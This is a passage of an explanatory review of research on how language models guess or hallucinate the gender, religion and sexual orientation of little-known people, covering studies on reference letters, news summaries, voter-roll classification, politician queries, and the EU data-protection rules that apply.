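| Real Aminas who are Christian | 48% | 12% | 40% |

The first two rows are identical, so an uninformative name makes no difference. The name Amina raises the share of "Islam" answers from 10% to 50%. The answers change little when the women are real. Compared with its answers about invented Aminas, the model says "Islam" 5 points more often for the real Muslim women and "Christianity" 2 points more often for the real Christian women. It gives the right religion for 67 of the 200 real women, or 34%. If it had guessed from the name alone, it would have been right for 60.

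The model wrongly calls 48 of the Christian women Muslim. It would have done so for about 10 if their names had been uninformative, so the name accounts for roughly 38 of the 48 errors. It also wrongly calls 8 of the Muslim women Christian. The direction of errors, measured from −1 to +1, is therefore (48 − 8) ÷ 56, or about +0.7 towards "Islam". The errors are hallucinations because the model answers without knowing the women, and they are biased because the name leads the model to answer "Muslim" in most of them.

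The tester would also need Muslims and Christians whose names are common among Christians. If the model called most of those Muslims Christian, these errors might cancel out the opposite errors in the totals, even though the model was following name cues in both cases. The tester should therefore report the results for each set of names separately.

The size of the sample depends on which effect the tester wants to detect. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is about

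n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the typical share of a given answer and d is the difference to detect. About 25 people per group are enough to detect the 40-point effect of the name, but detecting the 5-point effect of knowledge takes about 1,600. Invented names are easy to produce in large numbers, whereas little-known people with well-documented beliefs are not. A small test could therefore show that a model relies on names long before it could rule out a little knowledge.

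For gender, the names without a clear cue would have to be ones like Robin or Kim. For sexual orientation, names reveal so little that the first three rows should look almost the same, and the question without a subject becomes the most useful control. Many models may answer "unknown" in every row, which would produce no errors and show no lean in either direction. Removing the "unknown" option would then reveal which way they lean, but the tester should report those forced answers separately, because the models would not have given them otherwise.

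## What do studies find about gender?

Recent models almost never get a famous person's gender wrong. When the three models that Wang and Song tested in October 2026 recognised a public figure, they gave the recorded gender more than 99.9% of the time. Comparable rates for little-known people are hard to find, so most of the evidence about them is indirect. It comes from tests of whether models remember women and men equally well, and from studies of the gender models choose when they invent a person or have to guess.

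### Founders, actors and Nobel laureates

In *Evaluating LLMs for gender disparities in notable persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date. The researchers described an achievement and asked the models for the person's name. The questions covered Nobel Prize winners, winners of the Oscars for Best Actor and Best Actress, and start-up founders on a *Forbes* list, who were the least known of the three groups.

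The researchers asked each question five times at each of three levels of randomness, and accepted an answer if the surname was right. Recall is the share of right answers, and the rest are misses:

miss rate = 1 − recall = hallucination rate + rate of declined answers

With randomness at its lowest, the miss rates were:

| Task | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
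| Founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

Rhue and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 missed more Oscar-winning actresses than actors, but more male Nobel laureates than female ones. Fame probably explains much of this, since GPT-3.5 did better with the more prominent group in both cases. Female laureates had on average 260% more Google results than male laureates, while the actresses had 17% fewer than the actors. The researchers measured prominence but did not match women with equally prominent men, so these gaps are not good evidence of bias beyond the effect of fame. GPT-4 made so few mistakes about the prizewinners that most of its gender gaps could be due to chance.

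The results for founders are more relevant to obscure people. GPT-3.5 always gave a name, so all its misses were hallucinations. GPT-4 declined to answer more often than it hallucinated, so it gave a false name for at most about a third of the founders.

GPT-4 gave a name more often, and declined less often, when the founder was a woman. As a result, it was right more often about women, by about 5 percentage points, but also hallucinated more often about them. Counting only right answers would make GPT-4 seem to treat female founders better, while counting only false ones would make it seem to treat them worse. GPT-4 could have named women more often because these founders had received more press coverage, but Rhue and colleagues did not collect search counts for founders. They also inferred each founder's gender from the first name, so the study compares founders by the gender their names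 suggest.

The invented names are more revealing, because a model that has not learned who founded a company gives a likely name instead. In law and policy, women made up more than half of the founders on the list but only about 20% of the names each model returned. GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4, also invented more female names when a company's name contained words that tend to appear near "she" and "woman" in ordinary text. A company's name should be a weak clue to its founder's gender, so this looks like an effect of the prompt's wording.

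For the Nobel Prize, GPT-4's errors instead overrepresented women. About 95% of laureates were men, but only 85% of the names it wrongly gave were male. In physics, Marie Curie alone accounted for the excess of women. A model can therefore overstate the number of women in a field by repeatedly naming one famous woman.

Rhue and colleagues used two measures of fairness, which disagreed about the founders. The first, the demographic parity difference, is the gap between the miss rates for women and men. It was 0.010 for GPT-3.5 and 0.049 for GPT-4, so the older model looks fairer, but only because it failed on nearly everybody. The second is their own response concentration score:

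score = √(average over groups of (1 − |share of names returned − true share|)²)

When there are two groups whose shares add up to 1, this measure equals 1 minus the gap between the model's answers and the base rate. It rose from 0.686 for GPT-3.5 to 0.920 for GPT-4. Neither measure directly penalises hallucination. A model that invented every founder would get a perfect result on the first measure, and on the second too if it kept the right balance of women and men.

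### Do newer models remember men better?

No study seems to have directly repeated these three tasks with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is AttriBench, which controlled for fame and still found a gap in favour of white men, but it doesn't include truly obscure people.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) comes closer to covering little-known people. It scores how well models recognise people, including university computer scientists, most of whom are unknown to the public. Among the computer scientists, men scored 0.085 higher than women, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Two smaller groups of researchers showed a gap in the same direction, but chance could easily have produced it.

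Even the larger gap may not be caused by gender. The software that labelled people as men or women from their first names works poorly on Chinese, Japanese and Korean names, so the comparison over-represented people with Western names. Models also recognised people with East Asian surnames less well. The study therefore does not present 0.085 as an estimate of the effect of gender alone. It also compared people within the same profession without matching them on how much had been written about them.

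Matching these researchers on page views would not have helped much, because page views correlated with the recognition score at only 0.05 to 0.48 in technical and research groups, compared with about 0.85 among actors and athletes.

### What models add to reference letters

A second group of studies examines what models add to a text when not asked for a fact. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and a smaller model, Alpaca, write reference letters from short Wikipedia biographies. They made male and female versions of the biographies by swapping names and gendered words. Career details stayed the same, so differences between the letters must come from those swaps, not from fame or achievement.

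The researchers then used software to classify each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and "agentic" or "communal". Agentic language presents someone as a leader or achiever, while communal language presents them as warm and helpful. Across more than 10,000 letters, both models used significantly more agentic language for men than for women. ChatGPT's letters were also more positive about men, and Alpaca's were more formal when written for men. This is good evidence of bias in the letters as a whole.

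Wan and colleagues also concluded that the bias was stronger in hallucinated sentences, which they defined as those the biography did not support. In the examples they chose, one hallucinated sentence credits a woman with an "easygoing nature", while its counterpart credits a man with "natural talent".

However, the statistical tests do not support this second conclusion. The researchers tested whether men's invented sentences were more agentic than men's full letters, and whether women's invented sentences were less agentic than women's full letters. For ChatGPT, the result for women was highly significant, but the p-value for men was 1.00. In a one-sided test, this means that the difference went strongly in the opposite direction, so men's invented sentences were also less agentic than their letters.

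On all three measures and with both models, whenever the result for one gender was significant, the p-value for the other was 0.99 or 1.00. Invented sentences therefore differed from the full letters in the same direction for women and men. The shift might have been larger for one gender, but testing that would require comparing the invented sentences for women directly with those for men.

These sentences also may not be hallucinations in the usual sense, since a reference letter is supposed to contain praise and few biographies mention that somebody is a joy to work with. The study is strong evidence that a gendered name changes how a model describes someone, but much weaker evidence that hallucination makes the bias worse.

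### Invented people in news summaries

A hallucinated person is easier to identify in a news summary, because the name doesn't appear in the article. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, rewrote 683 news articles so that half of the people in each had male names and half had female names. They made 20 versions of each article and gave all 13,660 to seven models. Four were built for summarising, and three were versions of Meta's chat model Llama 2.

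The gender of the people in an article had almost no effect on whether a summary mentioned them. The method could detect such an effect, because when the researchers told one model to focus on women, its bias score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. But among the people the models added whose names had a clear gender, between 81% and 94% were men, depending on the model.

Most of the added men were famous. The most common names from Llama 2 included Mikhail Gorbachev, Richard Nixon and Erich Honecker, who were in the news when the articles first appeared. Models sometimes restored a name that the researchers had replaced, or added a first name to a surname. The summarising programs also attributed articles to journalists and commentators, such as the *CNN* contributor David Frum.

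Steen and Markert did not control for popularity here, and it is probably the main cause of the male majority. The mentions of these people are hallucinations, since the articles don't mention them, but many draw on what the model had learned about real events. The majority reflects who was in the news at the time, which is different from a model guessing that an unknown person is a man.

The size of the bias also depends on the base rate chosen. The researchers compared the invented people with an even split between women and men. In two large collections of news articles, they found that 62% of gendered words were male in one and 74% in the other. The excess of men would be smaller if measured against either figure, but it would not disappear.

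When an article reported a woman's appointment to a powerful position, one summarising program in the study sometimes added that she was the first woman in the post, which is closer to an unfounded claim about an individual. Its summaries contained "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. The underlying articles were the same for both genders, so fame cannot explain the difference, and in these cases a female name led the program to invent a fact.

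None of the newer tests described here repeats either experiment, and related tests give mixed results. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) asked models for the names of people in various academic fields. When prompted in Persian, the models gave mostly male names, and Gemini 2.0 Flash named no women in engineering or business. The study contrasts this with UNESCO figures in which women make up about 70% of engineering and science graduates in Iran. The same prompts in English produced more women's names, especially from GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1. Some newer models therefore still defaulted to men when inventing people, but this depended on the language of the prompt.

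### Guessing the gender of an unknown questioner

*DAIQ* gave 18 models 212 ordinary questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?". The questions contained no names, pronouns or other explicit clues about who had written them. For each one, a model had to pick the writer's gender, race, income, education and type of location, and give reasons.

The only options for gender were "Male" and "Female". The prompt did not offer "unknown", but the researchers counted an answer such as "cannot be determined" as an abstention. Their main measure, the response rate, is the rate of unfounded attribution under another name. It was close to 100% for Grok 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. The counts published for three of the models give these results:

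| Model | "Male" | "Female" | No gender | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 157 | 53 | 2 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 105 | 64 | 43 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 82 | 73 | 66% |

Most models leaned towards "male", but Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "female" more often. The models' choices also followed familiar stereotypes: they tended to attribute questions about software, security and finance to men, and questions about caregiving and travel planning to women. They often gave no reason for "male", or called it a neutral assumption, but usually justified "female" with a trait such as empathy. These explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer.

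Guesses about gender almost disappeared when the researchers used a second version of the prompt, which told the models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues. This was true even of models that had guessed nearly every time with the first version. The first version therefore shows which way a model leans, but not how often it would volunteer a gender in ordinary use. GPT-5's result is more informative because it abstained without being invited to.

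The questions do not identify anyone, so popularity cannot affect the results. There is also no answer key, so false guesses cannot be counted. The test measures unfounded guesses and which way they lean, so it provides evidence of bias but not of a hallucination rate.

The researchers also argue that the guesses affect how a model answers. They compared a model's normal answer to a question with answers written for a man and for a woman. The normal answer was slightly closer to the version for whichever gender the model had guessed. The model may be silently tailoring its answers to the guessed gender, but the question itself could also produce this pattern without the guess influencing the answer. For example, a question about mutual funds might lead a model both to guess "male" and to write an answer that it would hardly change for a man.

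A medical study confirms that the direction of such guesses depends on the model. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gave four models descriptions of patients with every clue to sex removed, and required them to choose "male" or "female". At the lowest randomness setting, ChatGPT chose "female" for 70% of the patients, DeepSeek for 62%, Claude for 58% and Gemini for 36%, so three of the four chose "female" more often than "male". Some illnesses are more common in one sex, so an even split would not necessarily be right, but that cannot explain the differences between the models, because they all read the same descriptions.

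### Why removing a stereotype can remove knowledge

Stopping such guesses by removing the stereotype from the model is difficult because a model learns facts and stereotypes about gender in the same way. It links both "sister" and "nurse" with "she" because each word often appears alongside "she" in text. Only the link with "sister" follows from the word's meaning, and nothing in the task of predicting text marks the difference.

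*DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tests language models for both gender knowledge and gender bias. It uses 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with a gendered word missing. In 984 of them, the rest of the sentence indicates the gender, as in "The waitress took off ___ apron". The other 1,522 are neutral, as in "The lawyer took off ___ coat". A good model should strongly favour one gender in the first kind and neither in the second.

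For each sentence, the researchers take the difference between the probabilities of the likeliest male word and the likeliest female word, ignoring its sign. The scores are then:

- specific score = the average difference in gender-specific sentences
- neutral score = 1 − the average difference in neutral sentences
- combined score = 2 × specific × neutral ÷ (specific + neutral)

A model that always gives both genders equal probability gets a perfect neutral score but a specific score of 0, which makes its combined score 0. The best model, XLNet-large, scored 57% on specific sentences and 90% on neutral ones, for a combined score of 70%. A person who did the same task scored 94%.

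The formula ignores the sign, so it measures a model's confidence whether or not the model is correct. A model that was certain of "his" after "waitress" would get the maximum score for that sentence. The specific score is therefore a rough measure of knowledge, but it still distinguishes models that look fair because they are weak.

This happened with compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Their neutral scores were 20 to 30 points higher than those of the full models, but their specific scores were at least 25 points lower. They were also worse at filling in blanks in general. On gender-specific sentences, the full BERT ranked a gendered word first 80% of the time, whether or not the gender was right, compared with 58% for the compressed version. In a test with only neutral sentences, the compression would have looked like a reduction in bias. Zakizadeh and colleagues found that methods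 designed to reduce bias usually caused a similar loss of gender knowledge.

The researchers replaced the names in the sentences with random ones to limit the influence of what a model remembers about particular people, so the test does not depend on anyone's popularity.

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, looked for the cause inside two newer open models, Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b. They used 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts in their data set. A factual prompt contains a word or name that they treat as indicating gender. For example, "The sister is nice, isn't" should continue with "she". A stereotypical prompt uses an occupation or trait instead, as in "The nurse is nice, isn't".

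For each type of prompt, the researchers searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections inside the model that could reproduce at least 80% of its behaviour. They then used the circuit for one type of prompt on another, which should work badly if facts and stereotypes rely on separate parts of the model. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes fully reproduced the model's behaviour when the clue was a pronoun.

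The researchers also tried to remove the stereotypes. They identified the neurons, or individual units of the network, that contributed most to stereotypical predictions, and set their output to zero. These are the shares of Llama's answers before and after they switched off 50 neurons:

| Prompts and answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical prompts: stereotyped gender | 79% | 53% |
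| Stereotypical prompts: opposite gender | 21% | 18% |
| Stereotypical prompts: neutral word | 0% | 30% |
| Factual prompts: expected gender | 100% | 90% |
| Factual prompts: opposite gender | 0% | 5% |
| Factual prompts: neutral word | 0% | 5% |

The change reduced stereotyping, and most of the lost answers became neutral words such as "they" or "person". But Llama also began to mistake the gender of words such as "sister", which it had always got right before. Switching off just ten neurons avoided most of this damage, but stereotyped answers fell by only about one percentage point, and correct factual answers fell by about the same amount.

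Veloso and Schütze conclude that switching off neurons is an unreliable way to remove bias, and that tests without factual prompts can miss the damage. Their evidence supports this for two fairly small models in English. It doesn't prove that stereotypes can't be removed while keeping factual gender, and they cite other methods that aim to do this.

"Factual gender" in this experiment mostly means the gender that is part of a word's meaning, so it does not test knowledge of individuals either, and a person's popularity is not a factor. Names are the exception, because the data set treats "Mary identifies as" as a factual prompt with the answer "female". Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that this assumption, which they take from earlier research, can be inaccurate.

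For an unknown person, that assumption is disputed. If a model answers "female" for Amina Kowalczyk because of her first name, this counts as gender knowledge under GKnow's rule, but a tester who objects to unfounded attributions would count it against the model. Some of what is recorded as lost knowledge in the data set might therefore be an improvement by the tester's standard. Of all the circuits, those for name prompts worked least well on other types of prompt. This suggests that models may infer gender from names partly in a different way, and that names could be treated separately.

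### People outside the two common values

Most of these studies allow only two genders. Rhue and colleagues sorted names into male and female, the questioner test offered two options, and the expected answer in GKnow is always one of two. A model that can answer only "male" or "female" will be wrong about every non-binary person it assigns a gender to, but this hardly affects its overall accuracy because Wikidata records so few non-binary people.

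*MISGENDERED* (2023) told models which pronouns a person used and then tested whether the models used them correctly. They often failed with "they", and even more often with neopronouns, newer alternatives such as "xe". Ignorance about the person cannot explain these errors, because the prompt stated the pronouns. The study suggests two causes, the rarity of neopronouns in training text and memorised links between names and pronouns. If the second is right, a name can override an explicit statement of someone's pronouns, and would probably have even more influence when the prompt doesn't state them.

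Showing the models a few examples of correct pronoun use improved the results, so unfamiliar language was part of the problem. Those models are now old, but *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) still reports lower accuracy for gender-neutral pronouns and neopronouns than for "he" and "she". These errors are biased in the sense that they affect one group more than others, but using the wrong pronoun for someone in a prompt is a different error from misstating a real person's gender from memory.

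## What do studies find about religion and sexual orientation, and who is harmed?

Few studies have tested models on the religion or sexual orientation of little-known real people. The closest evidence comes from questions about gay politicians, guesses about voters' religions and descriptions of people the models invented. The main studies of sexual orientation also used now-outdated models.

### Questions about gay politicians in India and Ireland

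Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025), in *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, asked people to find out whether their countries had elected any LGBTQIA+ politicians, and when. The term covers transgender people as well as gay, lesbian and bisexual people, so the study mixes gender identity with sexual orientation. Some participants could use only ChatGPT 3.5 and the others only Google. They had up to two hours and worded their own questions. These are the numbers who got the right answer:

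| Politicians | ChatGPT 3.5 | Google |
|---|---|---|
| India, state legislators | 3 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| India, members of parliament | 12 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| India, village councils | 0 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Ireland, county councillors | 0 of 34 | 16 of 30 |
| Ireland, members of parliament | 1 of 34 | 18 of 30 |
| Ireland, members of the European Parliament | 1 of 34 | 9 of 30 |
| Ireland, prime ministers and their deputies | 8 of 34 | 18 of 30 |

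ChatGPT sometimes denied that openly LGBTQIA+ politicians existed in India and sometimes named the wrong people. When asked about state legislators, it answered 16 times that India had never elected anyone openly LGBTQIA+, and 6 times it made up names. When asked about village councils, it denied that there were such members in 15 answers, which also mentioned a lack of data. In the other 10, it named people who did not exist or activists who had not stood for election.

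The 12 correct answers about India's parliament are weak evidence that ChatGPT knew the facts, because India had no openly LGBTQIA+ members of parliament and these answers were also denials. A program that always answered "none" would have scored 25 out of 25 on that question and zero on the other two. The other 13 answers included real heterosexual politicians whom ChatGPT labelled LGBTQIA+, and one politician who did not exist.

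Of the 75 Indian answers, 43 were denials (31 of them wrong), 29 named the wrong people and 3 were right. Some of the wrong names belonged to no real person, and some belonged to activists who were openly LGBTQIA+ but had never held office, so the 29 answers should not be counted as 29 real people given a false orientation.

When asked about Ireland, ChatGPT mostly advised people to consult official websites, the authorities or LGBTQIA+ organisations. Only one answer denied that the country had LGBTQIA+ members of parliament. Jacob and colleagues counted the advice as a failure, which is reasonable in a test of finding information, but referring people to a better source is much safer than guessing somebody's sexual orientation. ChatGPT still falsely labelled at least two Irish politicians.

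The wording of the tasks may explain part of the difference between the countries, because participants were asked whether there were any such politicians in the Indian task and how many there were in the Irish one. Jacob and colleagues could not check this because they were not allowed to collect the participants' prompts.

### Did ChatGPT mistake support for gay rights for being gay?

Jacob and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mislabelled one Irish politician because the politician often spoke up for sexual minorities. This is plausible because such a politician's name would appear near words like "gay" in training text, much as Barack Obama's appears near "Chicago", and a model can turn such an association into a false claim. The same process would also explain why ChatGPT presented Indian activists as legislators.

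The study did not test this explanation. That would require equally prominent heterosexual politicians, some who support gay rights and some who don't. If a model called the supporters gay more often, the association would be a likely cause.

The study also has no comparison topic, so it can't separate bias from hallucination. ChatGPT 3.5 invented facts about many subjects. If participants had asked which legislators were trained dentists, it might have made up names or denied that there were any just as often. Only a higher error rate for LGBTQIA+ politicians than for a comparable group would suggest that the topic affected its answers.

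The questions also gave an orientation and asked for a name, whereas a test on little-known people starts with the name. A model may be poor at listing gay politicians yet never describe a particular politician as gay without being asked. The scores therefore don't show how often ChatGPT would have mislabelled a given person, and current models may behave quite differently.

### Why users believed the false labels

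Jacob and colleagues interviewed 23 of the participants within a week of each experiment. Of the 11 who had used ChatGPT, 2 had checked its answers, compared with 10 of the 12 who had used Google. Part of this gap arises because Google returns a list of pages, and a user has to compare several to get an answer. The interviewees were volunteers, nearly all in their twenties and mostly well off, so the proportions may not hold for other people.

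The interviewees' beliefs are more informative than how many of them checked ChatGPT's answers. One had thought a politician was straight but changed their mind after reading ChatGPT's answer and recalled that the politician's marriage had been troubled. Another cited a politician's hair and lack of a beard as support. A third accepted the false claim that India had four LGBTQIA+ members of parliament because it fitted the growing acceptance of gay people in the area. One participant passed the surprising news on to friends.

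In each case, the participant came up with reasons to believe an unsupported statement. This makes a false label hard to catch, since a stereotype that leads a model to a wrong answer may also convince the reader that the answer is right.

In a University College Dublin press release, *ChatGPT’s LGBTQIA+-related answers up to 84% less accurate than Google searches* (2025), Marco Bastos says he expects the problem to persist in later versions. (The 84% is a gap of 84 percentage points on two of the Indian questions.) He argues that people will check answers less as the tools come to seem more accurate. He may well be right, but the study did not compare models of different accuracy. A more accurate model also gives users fewer false labels to believe, so total harm could fall even if nobody checks anything.

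### Why invented people were mostly gay or bisexual

Asked to complete "Amina Kowalczyk's sexual orientation is", a model might be expected to answer "heterosexual", since most people are. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* found nearly the opposite when four models wrote profiles of invented people that had to include a sexual orientation. GPT-4o mini gave these answers:

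| What the prompt contained | Heterosexual | Gay or lesbian | Bisexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's name | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| A woman's name | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| The words "Baby Boomer" | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| The words "Generation Z" | 2% | 0% | 98% |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+, also described most of the named people as gay or bisexual. The study offers two plausible explanations but tested neither. Web text may mention someone's orientation mainly when they are not heterosexual, and the people who rate answers during training may prefer profiles that include minorities.

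The people are invented, so these answers cannot be hallucinations about a real person. They show a strong default that is far from the base rate and depends heavily on the wording. Names typical of Baby Boomers produced heterosexual profiles 18% of the time, while the words "Baby Boomer" produced them 98% of the time.

Asking for a profile also encourages a model to make up details, and these models date from 2024. The result is a reason not to assume that models answer "heterosexual" by default, but it is not an estimate of what a current model would answer about Kowalczyk.

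### Religion guessed from a name

There is also little research on religious bias in language models. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), which examines religious framing in financial advice, describes the literature as "scant and still emerging". *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites a 2026 preprint whose title describes the subject as significantly understudied.

Some recent tests cover religion, but they examine what models associate with religious groups, not which religion a model would assign to a little-known person. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) tested six models on 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. For every model and language, religion produced more lopsided choices than gender or race did. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) asked models about converting from one religion to another, then swapped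 the two religions. The models were consistently more positive about some conversions than about the reverse. The study does not call this bias, because religions differ in how they treat new members.

The profile study addresses that question more directly. Its models usually described people as Christian or gave them no religion, but certain names changed this. All four models described 72% to 82% of the people with names associated with white Americans as Jewish, and 40% to 50% of those with names associated with Black Americans as Muslim. Llama described 24% of the first group as rabbis. But when the prompt gave a person's race and no name, GPT-4o mini described every white and every Black person as Christian. The models were therefore probably reacting to the particular names the researchers chose, not to race in general.

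The best evidence about real people comes from voter rolls. Dasanaike has repeated the Lebanese test, in which models choose a voter's religious group from a name and region. These are the shares of voters whom they classified correctly in four of the seven groups:

| Group | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4 | GLM-5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 97% | 96% | 91% | 79% |
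| Sunni | 77% | 51% | 46% | 51% |
| Druze | 55% | 50% | 26% | 1% |
| Greek Catholic | 34% | 6% | 2% | 8% |

Some of these errors were unavoidable, because names and regions don't always identify a person's group. Dasanaike built a statistical classifier from the voter roll itself, and it was right about 63% of the time across the seven groups, compared with 66.5% for Gemini. But a lack of information can't explain why GLM-5-Turbo identified almost none of the Druze, since Gemini identified more than half of them from the same names and regions. GLM-5-Turbo's errors fell much more heavily on that group, which is a form of bias, whatever caused it.

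Dasanaike also had models guess the religion of voters across India, then compared the totals with the census:

| Religion | Census | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 79.8% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 83.4% |
| Muslim | 14.2% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| Christian | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Buddhist | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Gemini's totals for the large groups were very close to the expected numbers, but it may still have mislabeled individuals, because a Muslim labeled Hindu and a Hindu labeled Muslim cancel out. Among the small groups, all three models found fewer than a third of the expected number of Buddhists, and GPT-4o found about a third of the expected Christians. In tests across several countries, Dasanaike found that models tended to choose the largest group when groups shared names. Models are therefore likely to label a little-known Indian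 Christian with a common Hindu name as Hindu, a wrong answer that looks well founded.

At least in Lebanon, these answers were unfounded attributions, though many happened to be true. The tests also gave the models a list of religions and asked them to classify people, so the results show what models can guess when a user wants them to.

Ordinary people can also check models' answers about themselves, which avoids the gaps in Wikidata. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a tool for this and used it in studies with EU residents, covering eight models. According to PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT 4o more about you than you think*, the tool tests whether a model favours the true value of a property over up to 20 false ones across several phrasings, and treats a consistent preference as a sign of memorisation. For religion, that would be a weak sign,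 since a guess based on the name would also stay the same across phrasings.

### Guessing from what somebody has written

A model can also infer personal traits from a person's own words, which is different from guessing them from a name. If Kowalczyk posts about fasting during Ramadan, a model that reads the post and infers that she is Muslim has evidence about her in particular. The inference isn't unfounded, but it may still invade her privacy.

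By 2023, models were already good at inferring personal details from what people wrote. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer complained about a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived there. Software that removes personal details from text did not prevent many of these inferences, because the models could use slang and context that the software left in place.

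Staab and colleagues did not include religion or sexual orientation among the eight attributes. They also wrote the answer key themselves by reading the comments, so the 85% figure measures agreement with careful human readers, who could be wrong.

Orientation appears to be harder to infer. In an informal test from 2024, GPT-3.5 read about 300 words from each of a set of old OKCupid dating profiles whose writers had stated their gender and orientation. It identified gender correctly for 86% of the writers but orientation for only 67%. Because 93% were straight, always answering "straight" would have been more accurate. Most of the 33% that GPT-3.5 got wrong must therefore have been straight people it labelled gay or bisexual.

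The essays may still have contained clues to orientation despite the 67% figure, because a model can detect real clues and give them too much weight. But anyone who used GPT-3.5 to look for gay people in this way would have found mostly straight people. Newer models may be more accurate, which would lower the risk of mislabeling straight people as gay but raise the risk of exposing gay people.

### How false and true labels do harm

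A false label can be as dangerous as a true one, because people act on what they believe. Gay sex was a crime in India until 2018 and in Ireland until 1993, and it still is in many countries. Someone whose family or employer wrongly believes they are gay may face the same rejection or violence as someone who is. To deny the label, they have to discuss a private matter in public, and they may still not convince people who have already found reasons to believe it.

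A true label takes away the person's choice of whom to tell and when, and the disclosure may be impossible to undo. Suppose Kowalczyk is bisexual and has told only two friends. A model that has no information about her outputs "bisexual" because that is its default for women's names, and a colleague reads the answer. The output isn't leaked information, but the effect on Kowalczyk could be much the same, because the colleague can't tell a correct guess from a memorized fact.

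Religion carries similar risks, and an answer's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will cause harm. Leaving Islam is a crime in some countries, and in many more, people who leave can lose their families. If Kowalczyk had left the faith, the correct answer, "none", could endanger her in such a place, and the false answer "Islam" might protect her. Elsewhere, the same false answer could expose her to discrimination against Muslims.

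A label can also affect what a model writes next. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* reviews several studies in which models associated Islam with violence and terrorism. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) found that models, like people, expressed more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities when answering survey questions, and that the models also stereotyped them in stories. A model that wrongly labels someone Muslim or gay might then describe that person less favourably, but no study described here tests both steps together.

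The false denials in the Indian experiment harm people through omission rather than exposure. Openly LGBTQIA+ politicians disappear from the record, and a user may conclude that people like them cannot win elections. Making a model deny or withhold everything would reduce the risk of exposure but cause more of these omissions. There is rarely a good reason to state a private person's orientation, but there is little reason to withhold it when someone has spoken about it publicly.

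### What European data-protection law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 5 requires this data to be accurate, and whoever is responsible for it must take every reasonable step to correct or erase mistakes without delay. Article 9 bars organisations from processing data that reveals religious beliefs or concerns sexual orientation unless an exception applies, for example because the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the information public.

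The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that Article 9 covers information that reveals sexual orientation indirectly, as a partner's name can. In 2023, in a case involving Meta (C-252/21), it added that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

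On this reading, a chatbot's statement that Kowalczyk is Muslim could fall under Article 9 even if it were a wrong guess from her first name. Neither case was about a language model, though. Taken to its limit, the broad reading would also have the awkward result of making an ordinary list of names sensitive data, because a name like Amina hints at a religion, but a chatbot that states the religion outright is a clearer case.

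It is less clear whether the model itself contains personal data than whether its answers do. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) summarises a discussion paper in which Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued that the model does not, partly because training converts text into abstract mathematical representations that no longer refer to particular people. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, instead proposes treating a link between a person, a property and a value as personal data if the model has learned it well enough for someone to recover it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that the answer depends on the model.

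Staufer's test works better for facts that a model has memorised than for guesses. If a model answers "Islam" for everyone called Amina, it may not have stored any link between Kowalczyk and Islam that a developer could correct or delete. The developer could block answers about Kowalczyk, but would have to do the same for each person who complained, or stop the model from guessing at all.

In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of a private individual after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murder. The answer also included true details, such as his home town. noyb argued that the answer broke the accuracy rule in Article 5 and that a general warning about possible mistakes was not enough. Because the complaint concerned a crime, it is unclear from this case how regulators would treat a false claim about someone's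 religion or sexual orientation, but the accuracy rule applies to those claims too.

### When models refuse to label people

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also prohibit customers from using its models to classify people by their personal traits, and list inferring sensitive attributes as an example. These policies apply to customers, so a model may still answer a request that violates them.

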